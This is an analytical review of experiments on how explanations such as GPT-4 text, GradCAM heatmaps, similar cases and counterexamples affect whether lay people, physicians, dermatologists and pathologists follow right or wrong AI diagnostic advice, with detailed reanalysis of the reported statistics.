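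The chest X-ray experiment suggests that text can persuade more than a picture even when it is allowed to express doubt. Kayser and colleagues trained their model on explanations from radiology reports, so that it learned to express the degrees of certainty that doctors use. People still followed wrong suggestions more often with its explanations than with heatmaps. But this model, too, received a label and wrote an explanation for it, so neither experiment shows what happens when the text can argue against the label.

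A 2026 experiment comes closer, because the language model both chose the diagnosis and wrote the reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. GPT-4 gave the others a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

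The radiologists were most accurate with the step-by-step text, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those with the brief answer (p = 0.040). When the diagnosis and the reasoning were both wrong, they followed the step-by-step text 30.4% of the time and the brief answer 30.6% of the time. With the list, they followed a wrong first suggestion 80.0% of the time when its explanation was also wrong and 63.3% of the time when its explanation was correct.

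| Version of GPT-4's advice | Average length | Followed when diagnosis and explanation were wrong | Followed when only the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 63 words | 30.6% | 81.2% |
| List of five diagnoses | 209 words | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 30.4% | 94.0% |

Judging by these figures, people do not necessarily defer more to wrong advice when the text is detailed, or less when it mentions alternatives. The list and the step-by-step text were about equally long, so length cannot explain their different effects. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities seems complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

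However, the comparison has a serious weakness. GPT-4 gave a wrong first answer in about four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with the brief answer and seven with the list, and these were not all the same cases. The radiologists may have agreed with more of the list's mistakes because those cases were harder. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of the step-by-step text disappeared, although this left them with fewer cases. The brief answer often included a short reason, so the experiment compares longer text with shorter text and has no condition with only a label.

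The results in the last column of the table also resemble those for poor explanations of moles. The radiologists accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the step-by-step reasoning was faulty, slightly more than the 90.8% they accepted when it was sound. They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves and ignored the reasoning, which lay people can rarely do with a mole.

The instructions to GPT-4V are unlikely to explain the whole effect, since text also misled people in the X-ray and chatbot experiments, which did not use those instructions. They probably made the effect stronger, though, because they removed hesitations and contradictions that a lay reader could have noticed, and left a list of signs that the reader could find in the photograph even when the label was wrong.

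## What do other experiments show about heatmaps and similar cases?

Xu and colleagues' experiment did not establish whether heatmaps and similar cases make people defer more than the label alone does. Other researchers have tested both kinds of explanation, but mostly with images of birds, dogs and household objects, or with doctors as participants.

### Can people tell from a heatmap that a label is wrong?

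In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. In many of the studies, participants judged whether a classifier had correctly identified a bird's species from 200 options. They saw a photograph and an explanation of the classifier's prediction, but not the name of the species, so they could not rely on what they already knew about birds.

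Besides GradCAM, the researchers tested three classifiers designed to be easier to explain. BagNet scores small regions of the picture separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the evidence it used. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the bird with small patches from training photographs, so their explanations are similar to showing past cases.

| Explanation | Right predictions that people accepted | Wrong predictions that people accepted | Rejection rate for wrong predictions ÷ rate for right ones |
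|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.2 |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.7 |
| ProtoPNet matching patches | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.7 |
| ProtoTree matching patches | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.1 |

The ratio in the last column would have to exceed 5 for a user to do better than an AI that is right 10 times in 12. The ratio for GradCAM was far below 5, and people who saw its heatmaps could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones.

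The researchers attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But they had no group without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. Participants may have tended to answer "correct" regardless of the heatmaps. The results show that the heatmaps were a poor guide to mistakes, but not that they increased people's trust.

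In a second task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible species, and chose the one for the correct species. With GradCAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong; chance was 25%. Yet when the classifier was wrong, they could identify the species it had predicted 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps helped participants somewhat in working out which label the classifier had predicted, but barely helped them judge whether that label was right. People classifying moles might therefore learn little more from a second heatmap, for the label the classifier did not predict, than they already learn from the predicted label.

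Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds for study, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as driving.

### Similar pictures of familiar objects and unfamiliar dogs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heatmaps with similar pictures directly. They asked 320 lay users whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. About half saw photographs of a wide range of objects and animals, and the others saw photographs of dog breeds. Everyone saw the label and its confidence score, and before each question they read a short definition of the category and saw three typical pictures of it.

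One group got no further help. Three groups also saw a heatmap, each made by a different method, and a fifth saw the three training pictures most similar to the photograph. The program chose these only from pictures with the predicted label, which is probably also how Xu and colleagues chose their similar cases. The table shows how often users judged the label correctly:

| Display | Objects and animals | Dog breeds |
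|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap of the pixels that best preserve the classifier's confidence | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

GradCAM made almost no difference in either task. Lay people did about as well with GradCAM as with heatmaps of the most noticeable object, which a separate program made without using the classifier. So even if GradCAM faithfully showed what the classifier used, that did not help people judge the classifier's labels.

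Similar pictures seemed to help with everyday objects but to do harm with dogs. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The similar pictures showed real lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so a user could see the mistake without knowing much about birds. With dogs, the similar pictures often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and lay users could not tell them apart.

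Moles are more like the dogs, because someone who has never heard of a dysplastic nevus is unlikely to notice how three melanomas differ from it. This would explain why wrong advice made Xu and colleagues' participants slightly less accurate when they saw similar cases than when they saw only the label, although the difference could be due to chance.

The harm with dogs is also uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but each group had only about 32 people, and a simple comparison of the averages gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points, larger than the difference of 4.5. With objects, they report that similar pictures were significantly better than two of the heatmaps but do not report a significant advantage over the confidence score alone.

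### How the AI's accuracy can reverse the result

Only a third of the labels in these tests were right, because the researchers deliberately included many of the classifier's mistakes. They had slightly altered half of the wrongly labelled photographs to fool it. They also estimated how well users would do on dog photographs in an ordinary, unaltered mix, where most labels are right. In this estimate, users with similar pictures scored highest, at 82.9%, compared with an average of about 76% for those with only the confidence score or a heatmap. An automatic rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% scored 81.1%.

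A change in how readily people accept the AI's labels can explain both results, because the overall effect of such a change depends on how often the AI is right. In the mole experiment, showing similar cases rather than the label alone added 2.3 points to the gain from right advice and 2.4 points to the loss from wrong advice. Because the AI was right on 10 photographs in 12, people gained 1.5 points more overall with similar cases. If it had been right only a third of the time and people had reacted the same way, they would have gained 0.8 points less than with the label alone.

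An explanation that makes people defer more can therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another. Nguyen and colleagues found that users tended to accept more labels with most of the explanations. But greater acceptance cannot explain the results with everyday objects. On the altered photographs, where every label was wrong, users shown similar pictures were about 4 points more accurate than those shown only the confidence score, which means they rejected more of the wrong labels.

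### Heatmaps of skin lesions

Evidence from skin images also suggests that heatmaps have little effect on accuracy, although it comes mainly from clinicians. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an experiment by Chanda and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed 15 images as melanoma or nevus three times: alone, with the AI's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis plus an explanation. The explanation named features of the lesion and marked them with GradCAM-based maps. According to Allen and colleagues, the AI's diagnosis improved the clinicians' accuracy, and adding the explanation increased their confidence but did not improve their accuracy further.

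The clinicians all saw the explanations last, when they had had the most practice with the images. That practice should have favoured the explanations, but the clinicians had also committed to an answer twice by then and may have been reluctant to change it. The explanations combined words with maps, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either. Ventura and colleagues' study of 418 lay users doesn't isolate the effect of a heatmap, because every participant saw one.

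Heatmaps can be more useful to researchers looking for a pattern across many images. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) examined GradCAM maps for a whole training set. They noticed that the classifier relied more on the surrounding skin when it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by years of sun exposure. That skin is a valid clue because it usually shows sun damage too.

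The researchers then taught medical students to look for that damage. Among 189 students, correct diagnoses of pigmented actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, and correct diagnoses across all seven conditions rose from 55.2% to 59.1%. The students benefited from a rule that experts had worked out from thousands of heatmaps, whereas a lay person with one heatmap of one mole would have to work it out alone.

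### Which past cases should the program show?

Tschandl and colleagues also tested similar cases, with 302 readers from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists. Each test contained 28 images, which readers sorted into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one type of support. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis. It did not improve when they saw similar cases or a single score for the probability that the lesion was malignant.

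The result for the malignancy score doesn't apply to a choice between melanoma and nevus, because a score of 84% malignant then means the AI's answer is melanoma. When there are seven options, the reader still has to guess which malignant condition the lesion is.

The similar-case display also differed greatly from the one in the mole experiment. For every lesion, it showed the four most similar images from each of the seven diagnoses, 28 in all. Every diagnosis had the same number of images, so readers could learn something only by comparing the pictures. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds per image with this display, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer pictures as the test went on.

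*Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023) found a large benefit from a different display. The program showed the six most similar images regardless of diagnosis, each marked with its true diagnosis. One dermatologist and eight trainees each diagnosed 100 images alone and, after a day's break, diagnosed them again with the similar cases. Their average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. They corrected 224 wrong answers and changed only 20 right answers to wrong ones.

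The way the program chose cases is the most obvious reason for the disagreement with Tschandl and colleagues:

| Experiment | Cases shown | Can the mix of diagnoses warn the user? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Three closest with the predicted label | No | Better with objects, worse with dogs |
| Xu and colleagues | Three close cases, probably all with the predicted label | Probably not | No clear difference from the label alone |
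| Tschandl and colleagues | Four closest from each of seven diagnoses | No, because the mix never changes | No improvement on working alone |
| Gassner and colleagues | Six closest, whatever their diagnosis | Yes | Large improvement on working alone |

The system that Gassner and colleagues built often retrieves similar images with conflicting diagnoses. For a true melanoma, on average 69% of the six closest images were melanomas, so about two of the six had another diagnosis. For a true nevus, 95% were nevi. Showing only images with the predicted label would have hidden these conflicts.

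However, the six diagnoses also work as a prediction. Someone who always chose the most common diagnosis among them would have scored 89.2%, more than the readers did. The readers may have improved because the display gave them an accurate answer, not because they compared the pictures. To test this, a study would need a group that saw only the predicted diagnosis. The readers also saw the same images twice, so practice could explain some of the gain, although the researchers had rotated the images to make them harder to recognise.

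The mixed diagnoses also didn't prevent all mistakes. The most common diagnosis was wrong for about 97 of the 900 judgments, and in 12 of those the reader switched from a right answer to that diagnosis. That is a loss of about 12 points before counting any answers that improved, compared with 17.0 points for lay people with similar cases in the mole experiment. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that similar cases can mislead trained readers even when the program doesn't filter them.

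Tschandl and colleagues also tested deliberately wrong advice, but only as probabilities. The 155 readers had a median gain of 9.5% with the normal AI and a median loss of 6.3% when the researchers gave the highest probability to a wrong diagnosis. They did not repeat this with similar cases, so their experiment cannot show whether comparing pictures would have protected the readers.

A visible mismatch between the cases and the mole is an unreliable sign that the label is wrong, because a classifier doesn't measure similarity the way people do. Kim, Meister and colleagues asked participants to rate how alike matched patches of bird images were. For the ProtoTree model, the correlation between these ratings and the model's own similarity scores was only 0.06. A user may therefore reject a correct label because the three cases look nothing like the mole.

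The rating task may also have affected how people used the pictures. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's matches had to compare each pair before they judged the prediction, and they rejected more wrong predictions than those who saw GradCAM heatmaps. Xu and colleagues did not require their participants to compare anything, so some may have only glanced at the similar cases and taken three matching labels as confirmation.

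### Counterexamples: showing the other diagnosis

A program can also show a *counterexample*, a picture that resembles the user's mole but has a different label. If the classifier mislabels a dysplastic nevus as a melanoma, the program could show a similar melanoma beside a similar nevus. The user would then learn that harmless moles can also have ragged edges and mottled colour, which three melanomas alone would not show.

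Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, describe a program called ABELE that generates such pictures artificially:

1. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses the photograph into a short list of numbers, from which it can rebuild a similar picture.
2. The program varies these numbers to make many new pictures, discards implausible ones and has the classifier label the rest.
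3. It fits a small decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules, that separates pictures with the original label from pictures with other labels.
4. It uses these rules to generate *exemplars*, which get the same label as the photograph, and *counter-exemplars*, which get a different one.

ABELE doesn't need images of past patients' lesions when it is in use, but the pictures it generates have no confirmed diagnosis. Its exemplar of melanoma is an artificial picture that the classifier classifies as melanoma. If the classifier regularly misclassifies dysplastic nevi as melanomas, ABELE can generate pictures of dysplastic nevi and present them as melanomas. Similar cases from real patients don't have this problem, because a doctor has diagnosed each lesion.

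Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, showed ABELE's pictures to 156 people with and without medical training. In each of ten questions, participants first chose between two diagnoses for an unlabelled lesion, using two exemplars and two counter-exemplars. Those without specific medical knowledge were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for those with a background in medicine or dermatology. Nobody did the task without the pictures, so these figures don't measure how much the pictures helped.

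The participants then saw a labelled lesion and rated their confidence in the label before and after seeing ABELE's explanation. Average confidence rose from 67.7% to 77.1%. The researchers had included one wrong label, in the sixth question, and paired it with equally misleading exemplars and counter-exemplars. Participants were initially less confident in this label than in any other, at 53.1%, but their confidence rose by 22% after they saw the explanation, the largest increase for any label.

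People apparently had some justified doubt about the wrong label, and the explanation weakened that doubt despite including counter-exemplars. But this result comes from a single lesion, and confidence that starts low has more room to rise. The study also measured people's confidence in the diagnosis rather than whether they accepted it.

Both experts and non-experts found the exemplars more helpful than the counter-exemplars. The researchers suggest that this is because their classifier chose among eight diagnoses, so a counter-exemplar rules out only one of seven alternatives, which may be irrelevant. For example, the program's interface showed one melanoma with a counter-exemplar of a dermatofibroma, a harmless growth of a different kind. If the only choices were melanoma and nevus, a counter-exemplar would always show the only alternative, so it could be more useful to a person with a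 mole.

Counterexamples still require the user to see which picture the mole resembles more. The readers in Tschandl and colleagues' study were shown similar images from every diagnosis, including counterexamples to whichever answer they favoured, but they did not improve. However, they had to compare 28 pictures, and a choice between melanoma and nevus would need only a few.

### Can explanations teach novices to do without the AI?

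Lay people might use similar cases and heatmaps better if they learned from them first. Barigye tested this in a 2025 student project at the University of Queensland, *Developing an explainable artificial intelligence tool for training novices*. Novices classified 40 lesions as melanoma or nevus, in alternating blocks of 6 for training and 14 for testing. The project compared GPT-5's explanations, highlighted regions, the four most similar lesions, and handmade examples of typical features.

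Average accuracy was 56.5%, which is fewer than three correct answers out of 40 above guessing, and it was about the same in every group. Participants nevertheless reported more confidence in their ability to tell melanomas from nevi. The three visual explanations also came with a short text, so the experiment did not cleanly compare words with pictures. Barigye's summary gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error, so the similar accuracy across groups is weak evidence that the explanations were equally effective.

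The result does not contradict the gains in the mole experiment. Xu and colleagues' participants could improve their accuracy just by copying the AI's answer for the mole in front of them, whereas Barigye's novices had to learn something from a few explained lesions and apply it to new ones.

*SketchXplain* (2026) turns the visible signs of the ABCDE rule into sketches to make the explanation easier to understand. A sketch could show a lay person the uneven border that a heatmap only covers with colour. The researchers studied the skin lesion sketches only qualitatively, partly because people would have needed substantial training in the signs before a quantitative test. It is therefore not yet known whether the sketches help anyone notice a wrong label.

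## Who defers most, and are clinicians more resistant?

In the mole experiment, Xu and colleagues found that the deferential lay participants, whose final answers were wrong both times the AI was wrong, were also less accurate without advice. On their own, they classified 65.8% of the photographs correctly, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. According to Zewe, Orson Xu concluded that the people who could gain most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead.

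### How many participants were deferential?

The advice raised the accuracy of deferential participants by 9.3 percentage points and that of the others by 3.8. The average gain was 6.1 points, so if *x* is the share of deferential participants,

9.3*x* + 3.8(1 − *x*) = 6.1,

which gives an *x* of about 42%. The starting accuracies of the two groups give the same share.

This share also helps narrow the earlier range of switching rates. If 42% of people were wrong on both of the AI's mistakes, about 65% of all final answers on those photographs were wrong (0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42) and about 35% were right. The wrong advice had lowered people's accuracy by 17 points, so they must have started at about 52%. This means they switched to right advice in about 40% of disagreements and to wrong advice in about 33%. If people differed widely in how readily they followed the AI, their unaided accuracy on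 its mistakes was higher than 52%, and the two rates were further apart.

### Did deferential participants really know less?

The definition of deference creates part of its link with low skill, because less skilled people are more likely to get both photographs wrong even if they ignore the AI. The starting scores also include the two photographs that decide who counts as deferential. Suppose that all participants are equally skilled and equally ready to follow the AI. Each has a 52% chance of initially being right on a photograph the AI gets wrong, and a 33% chance of then switching to the AI's answer. By luck alone, about 42% of them would end up with both photographs wrong. This group would have started with an average of about 0.5 right answers on the two photographs, compared with about 1.4 for the rest. Over 12 photographs, that is a difference of about 7.5 points in starting accuracy.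 The actual difference was 6.7 points, or 8.2 after adjustment for background, so it could have arisen without any difference in skill.

Deferential participants did follow the AI more, though. They classified about 9.0 of the 12 photographs correctly, all of them among the ten that the AI had labelled correctly. The others classified about 9.2 correctly, including at least one that the AI had got wrong. On the ten correctly labelled photographs, deferential participants were therefore right 90% of the time and the others at most 82%, an advantage that bad luck or poor eyesight would not have produced.

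A fairer test of skill would compare the two groups' first answers on only those ten photographs, which weren't used in the definition. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the gap there is between zero and about 4 points. The experiment shows that some people followed the AI much more than others, but it gives little evidence that they did so because they were worse at the task. Both groups also ended up about equally accurate, so deferring more did not reduce overall accuracy much with an AI that was right 10 times in 12.

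### Other traits that went with deference

People with experience of skin disease were 13.5 percentage points more likely to be deferential (p = 0.001), although they were about as accurate as everyone else. Participants aged 55 to 64 were about 60 points more likely to be deferential than those aged 18 to 24, but the wide margin of error suggests that the older group had only about 20 people.

People who trusted AI more were also more likely to defer to it. Each extra point on the score for attitudes to AI was associated with a 2.8 percentage point higher chance of being deferential. Participants gave these ratings after the task, so their trust may have resulted from following the AI.

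Physicians and medical students in a second experiment also took a short test of critical thinking. One question asks how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if 10 printers need 10 seconds to print 10 pages. The correct answer is 10 seconds, though 50 is tempting. Each extra point on the test was associated with a 4.4 percentage point lower chance of being deferential (p < 0.001). This may be because people who check their first thought also check the AI's answer, or because people who score well also know more medicine.

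### Physicians naming skin diseases

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues recruited 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, and 320 medical students. Participants saw 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, in order of preference. As they typed, the program offered matching names from a list of 445 skin diseases. Ten of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that clears by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer). The other two came from a set of 30 common conditions. The displays and the two orders of advice were the same as in the lay experiment.

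The researchers selected the photographs so that the AI classifier was right about 9.5 times in 12 on average. In testing, its balanced accuracy on the main diseases was only 47.8%, so the physicians received much better advice than the classifier would normally give.

Without advice, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three choices was right 16.1% of the time. These figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points with the AI. The gains varied by display:

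| Display | Gain in first-choice accuracy | Gain when any of the three choices counts |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score only | 25.8 | 45.0 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar cases | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Language model's text | 17.7 | 36.9 |

The text explanation produced the smallest gain for clinicians, though it had produced the largest for lay people. Clinicians gained 8.1 points less with the text than with the label alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better; p = 0.205 in the researchers' table). Zewe's statement that clinicians performed best with only the prediction refers to the averages for their first choice, and the order of those averages could easily have been different. When all three choices are counted, clinicians did best with heatmaps.

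The text may also have helped physicians judge their own accuracy. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.08. With the text, the correlation was 0.49 (p = 0.018 for the difference). In lay people, the text weakened this link when the AI was wrong.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points with any display, and no change was significant. Xu and colleagues call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall", but they acknowledge that some earlier studies found that wrong advice misled medical experts outside dermatology. The physicians also appeared more deferential when they saw the AI's advice first.

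The main problem with this claim is that the physicians had almost no accuracy to lose. Lay people gave up about a third of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. If physicians had done the same, their accuracy would have fallen by only about 4 points, from 11.5% to 7.7%. Assuming an even split between the two orders, about 19 physicians gave unaided first answers for each display. Together they would have judged about 48 photographs with wrong advice and initially got five or six right. A third of those is about two answers, a loss the experiment could not have distinguished from chance.

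Accuracy also doesn't capture most of the ways a physician could follow wrong advice in this task. If a physician looks at a Lyme rash, types "ringworm", and then adopts the AI's suggestion of pityriasis rosea, one wrong answer replaces another and accuracy stays the same. With moles there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to a wrong label also lost a right answer. To measure deference among physicians, the researchers would have to count how often the AI's wrong diagnosis appeared among the physicians' final answers but not their first ones.

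The physicians were also slow to accept good advice. If they had always put the AI's diagnosis first, about 79% of their first choices would have been right, but only 33% were. Assuming wrong advice had no effect, they moved the AI's correct diagnosis into first place in only about 31% of the cases they had initially got wrong. Lay people switched to right advice in about 40% of disagreements. Many physicians apparently added the AI's suggestion as a second or third possibility, since the gain in accuracy was twice as large when all three choices counted. That is sensible when a doctor is listing conditions to investigate, but it means that first choices alone may understate the AI's influence on the physicians' thinking.

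### What the students add

Judging moles and judging rashes are different tasks, so comparing lay people with physicians cannot isolate the effect of expertise. The medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. After adjustment for background, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0, p = 0.037). Participants who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those who knew less (interval 2.2 to 12.4, p = 0.005).

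These differences are small, and the measure is even less suitable here than in the lay experiment. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a 74% chance of missing every case that the AI got wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. The gains that the researchers report for deferential and other physicians imply that about five in six physicians were classed as deferential, twice the share among lay people. This mostly reflects how hard the task was, so it does not show that physicians deferred twice as much.

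For the same reason, a small difference in knowledge could explain the gap between physicians and students. If everyone ignored the AI, and students were right 8.3% of the time and physicians 11.5%, about 81% of students and 74% of physicians would count as deferential, a gap of 7 points. Deferential physicians had also started 19.4 points below the others, which is expected if the label mainly applies to people who could not name the disease.

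Xu and colleagues also report that students relied on the AI more than physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This suggests that physicians were more cautious, but not necessarily better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

Columbia DBMI goes further and says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience", but the researchers' model does not show a steady trend. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16.4 points less likely to be deferential, a significant difference. The differences for those with 5 to 10 years (4.0 points) and more than 20 years (3.1 points) were smaller and not significant.

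### Clinicians judging melanomas

Clinicians who regularly diagnose moles should have the best chance of noticing a wrong label. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* gives the full report of Chanda and colleagues' experiment, which included 116 clinicians. Their balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's label and 73.2% with the label and an explanation.

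When the AI was wrong, the clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time when they saw only the label and 67.9% when they also saw the explanation. This increase could be due to chance (p = 0.126). Both figures are close to the roughly 65% estimated for lay people in the mole experiment. The images were different, and clinicians would have made some of these mistakes without the AI, so the similarity does not prove that the two groups were equally suggestible. But it suggests that training does not reliably protect people from wrong labels.

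Clinicians with more experience of examining magnified images of lesions tended to gain slightly more from the explanation (correlation 0.20, p = 0.03). Those who rarely examined such images were the most accurate group with the label alone, and their accuracy fell the most when the explanation was added.

A second experiment did not confirm this pattern. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with only the AI's label and then with an explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), but the gain was unrelated to experience (correlation −0.08). The dermatologists saw the same images both times, so a second look could account for some of the improvement.

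The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. With the label alone, dermatologists fixed their gaze an average of 14.2 times on cases where they agreed with the AI and 19.6 times where they disagreed. With the explanation, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. Disagreement may have made them look harder, the extra looking may have led them to disagree, or difficult lesions may have caused both. The dermatologists disagreed with only about one label in seven, and slightly fewer when they had the explanation.

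### Pathologists under time pressure

Specialists in other fields also abandon correct answers after seeing wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but the researchers recorded a 7% rate of automation bias, in which experts abandoned a correct independent estimate to follow inaccurate advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. When the researchers modeled each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's, the AI's had almost as much weight as the expert's.

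Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. An expert's confidence therefore helps indicate how independent they are only if we know whether they felt it before or after the advice.

Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. A larger experiment with dermatologists shows that such percentages depend heavily on which cases the researchers count.

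### Caution without better judgment

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience to rate 24 lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". The dermatologists first rated each lesion without the AI, then saw its rating on the same scale and could change their own. The AI gave no explanation. The researchers told the dermatologists that it was about 80% accurate and made it wrong on five randomly chosen lesions.

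The published counts cover every judgment. When the AI was wrong, the dermatologists had been right at first in 569 cases and changed to a wrong answer in 82, or 14% (7% of all cases with wrong advice and 1.5% of all cases). When the AI was right, they had been wrong at first in 1,384 cases and corrected 139, or 10%. By the estimate above, lay people switched in about 33% of the first kind of case and 40% of the second. The dermatologists switched much less often, but they resisted right advice at least as strongly as wrong advice. Their accuracy rose by only about 1 point, to 65%, whereas following the AI every time would have given them 79%.

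The scoring exaggerates this a little. Küper and colleagues counted any slider position near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who became unsure could lose a right answer with a small movement, but correcting a firm wrong answer took a large one. When the researchers measured how far people moved the slider, they found slightly more movement towards right advice than towards wrong advice.

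To do better than the AI, a person must overrule its wrong labels much more often than its right ones. The table compares how close three groups came to doing this. The figures for lay people and clinicians are estimates from published averages. The clinician estimates are also based on the assumptions that the AI was right 80% of the time and gave no explanation.

| Group | Wrong labels overruled | Right labels overruled | Ratio | Ratio needed to beat the AI |
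|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people judging moles | 35% | 16% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Clinicians judging melanomas and nevi | 37% | 19% | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Dermatologists using the slider | 44% | 30% | 1.5 | 3.8 |

The dermatologists overruled the most wrong labels and also the most correct ones. Counting unsure answers as wrong lowers the dermatologists' ratio, and the three groups judged different images, so the table can't be used to rank the groups by skill. Still, no group came near the ratio it needed, and the trained groups showed no sign of being more selective than lay people. Expertise appears to protect people from wrong advice partly by making them less likely to follow advice in general.

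Küper and colleagues' psychological results support this. Dermatologists with more experience trusted the AI less, and this made them less likely to accept its answers, right or wrong. Greater trust made them more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. Enjoyment of demanding mental work, measured by questionnaire, predicted neither trust nor reliance. Dermatologists with more than five years of experience gained 1.1 points from the advice and those with less gained 0.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

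## What reduces deference to wrong advice?

The dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one, but they also ignored most of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. A remedy for deference can have the same drawback. In the mole experiment, right advice gave each lay person about 1.06 extra correct answers over 12 photographs, and wrong advice cost them about 0.34. If a remedy prevents a share *a* of the changes to right answers and a share *b* of the changes to wrong ones, overall accuracy improves only if

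0.34*b* > 1.06*a*,

which means that *b* must be more than about 3.1 times *a*. A warning that made people half as willing to follow every label would halve the harm from wrong advice, but it would also cut the overall gain from 6.1 percentage points to about 3. That might be worthwhile if most of the prevented mistakes were missed melanomas.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A simple remedy is to ask people for their own answer first. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to the Human-First or AI-First order. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average in the AI-First groups. The table gives the difference for each display after adjustment for people's backgrounds:

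| Display | Lay people, AI-First compared with Human-First | Physicians, AI-First compared with Human-First |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence score only | 9.7 points higher (p = 0.096) | 0.2 points lower (p = 0.978) |
| GradCAM heatmap | 9.9 points higher (p = 0.084) | 9.9 points higher (p = 0.198) |
| Similar cases | 9.8 points higher (p = 0.067) | 9.0 points higher (p = 0.412) |
| Language model's text | 7.4 points higher (p = 0.170) | 12.1 points higher (p = 0.150) |

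None of these differences is significant, but each lay comparison has only about 78 people per order. The four lay differences are similar in size and are all in the same direction. Pooling them gives about 311 people per order and a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so the average difference would just reach significance. The definition of deference also counts some unlucky or unskilled people as deferential, but random assignment should have spread them evenly between the two orders.

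The evidence about physicians is much weaker. Before adjustment, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the language model's text first, the largest rise for any display. But each group had only about 19 physicians, so three or four people could account for the rise. Orson Xu nevertheless told Columbia DBMI that text shown first "produced particularly strong deference" among physicians.

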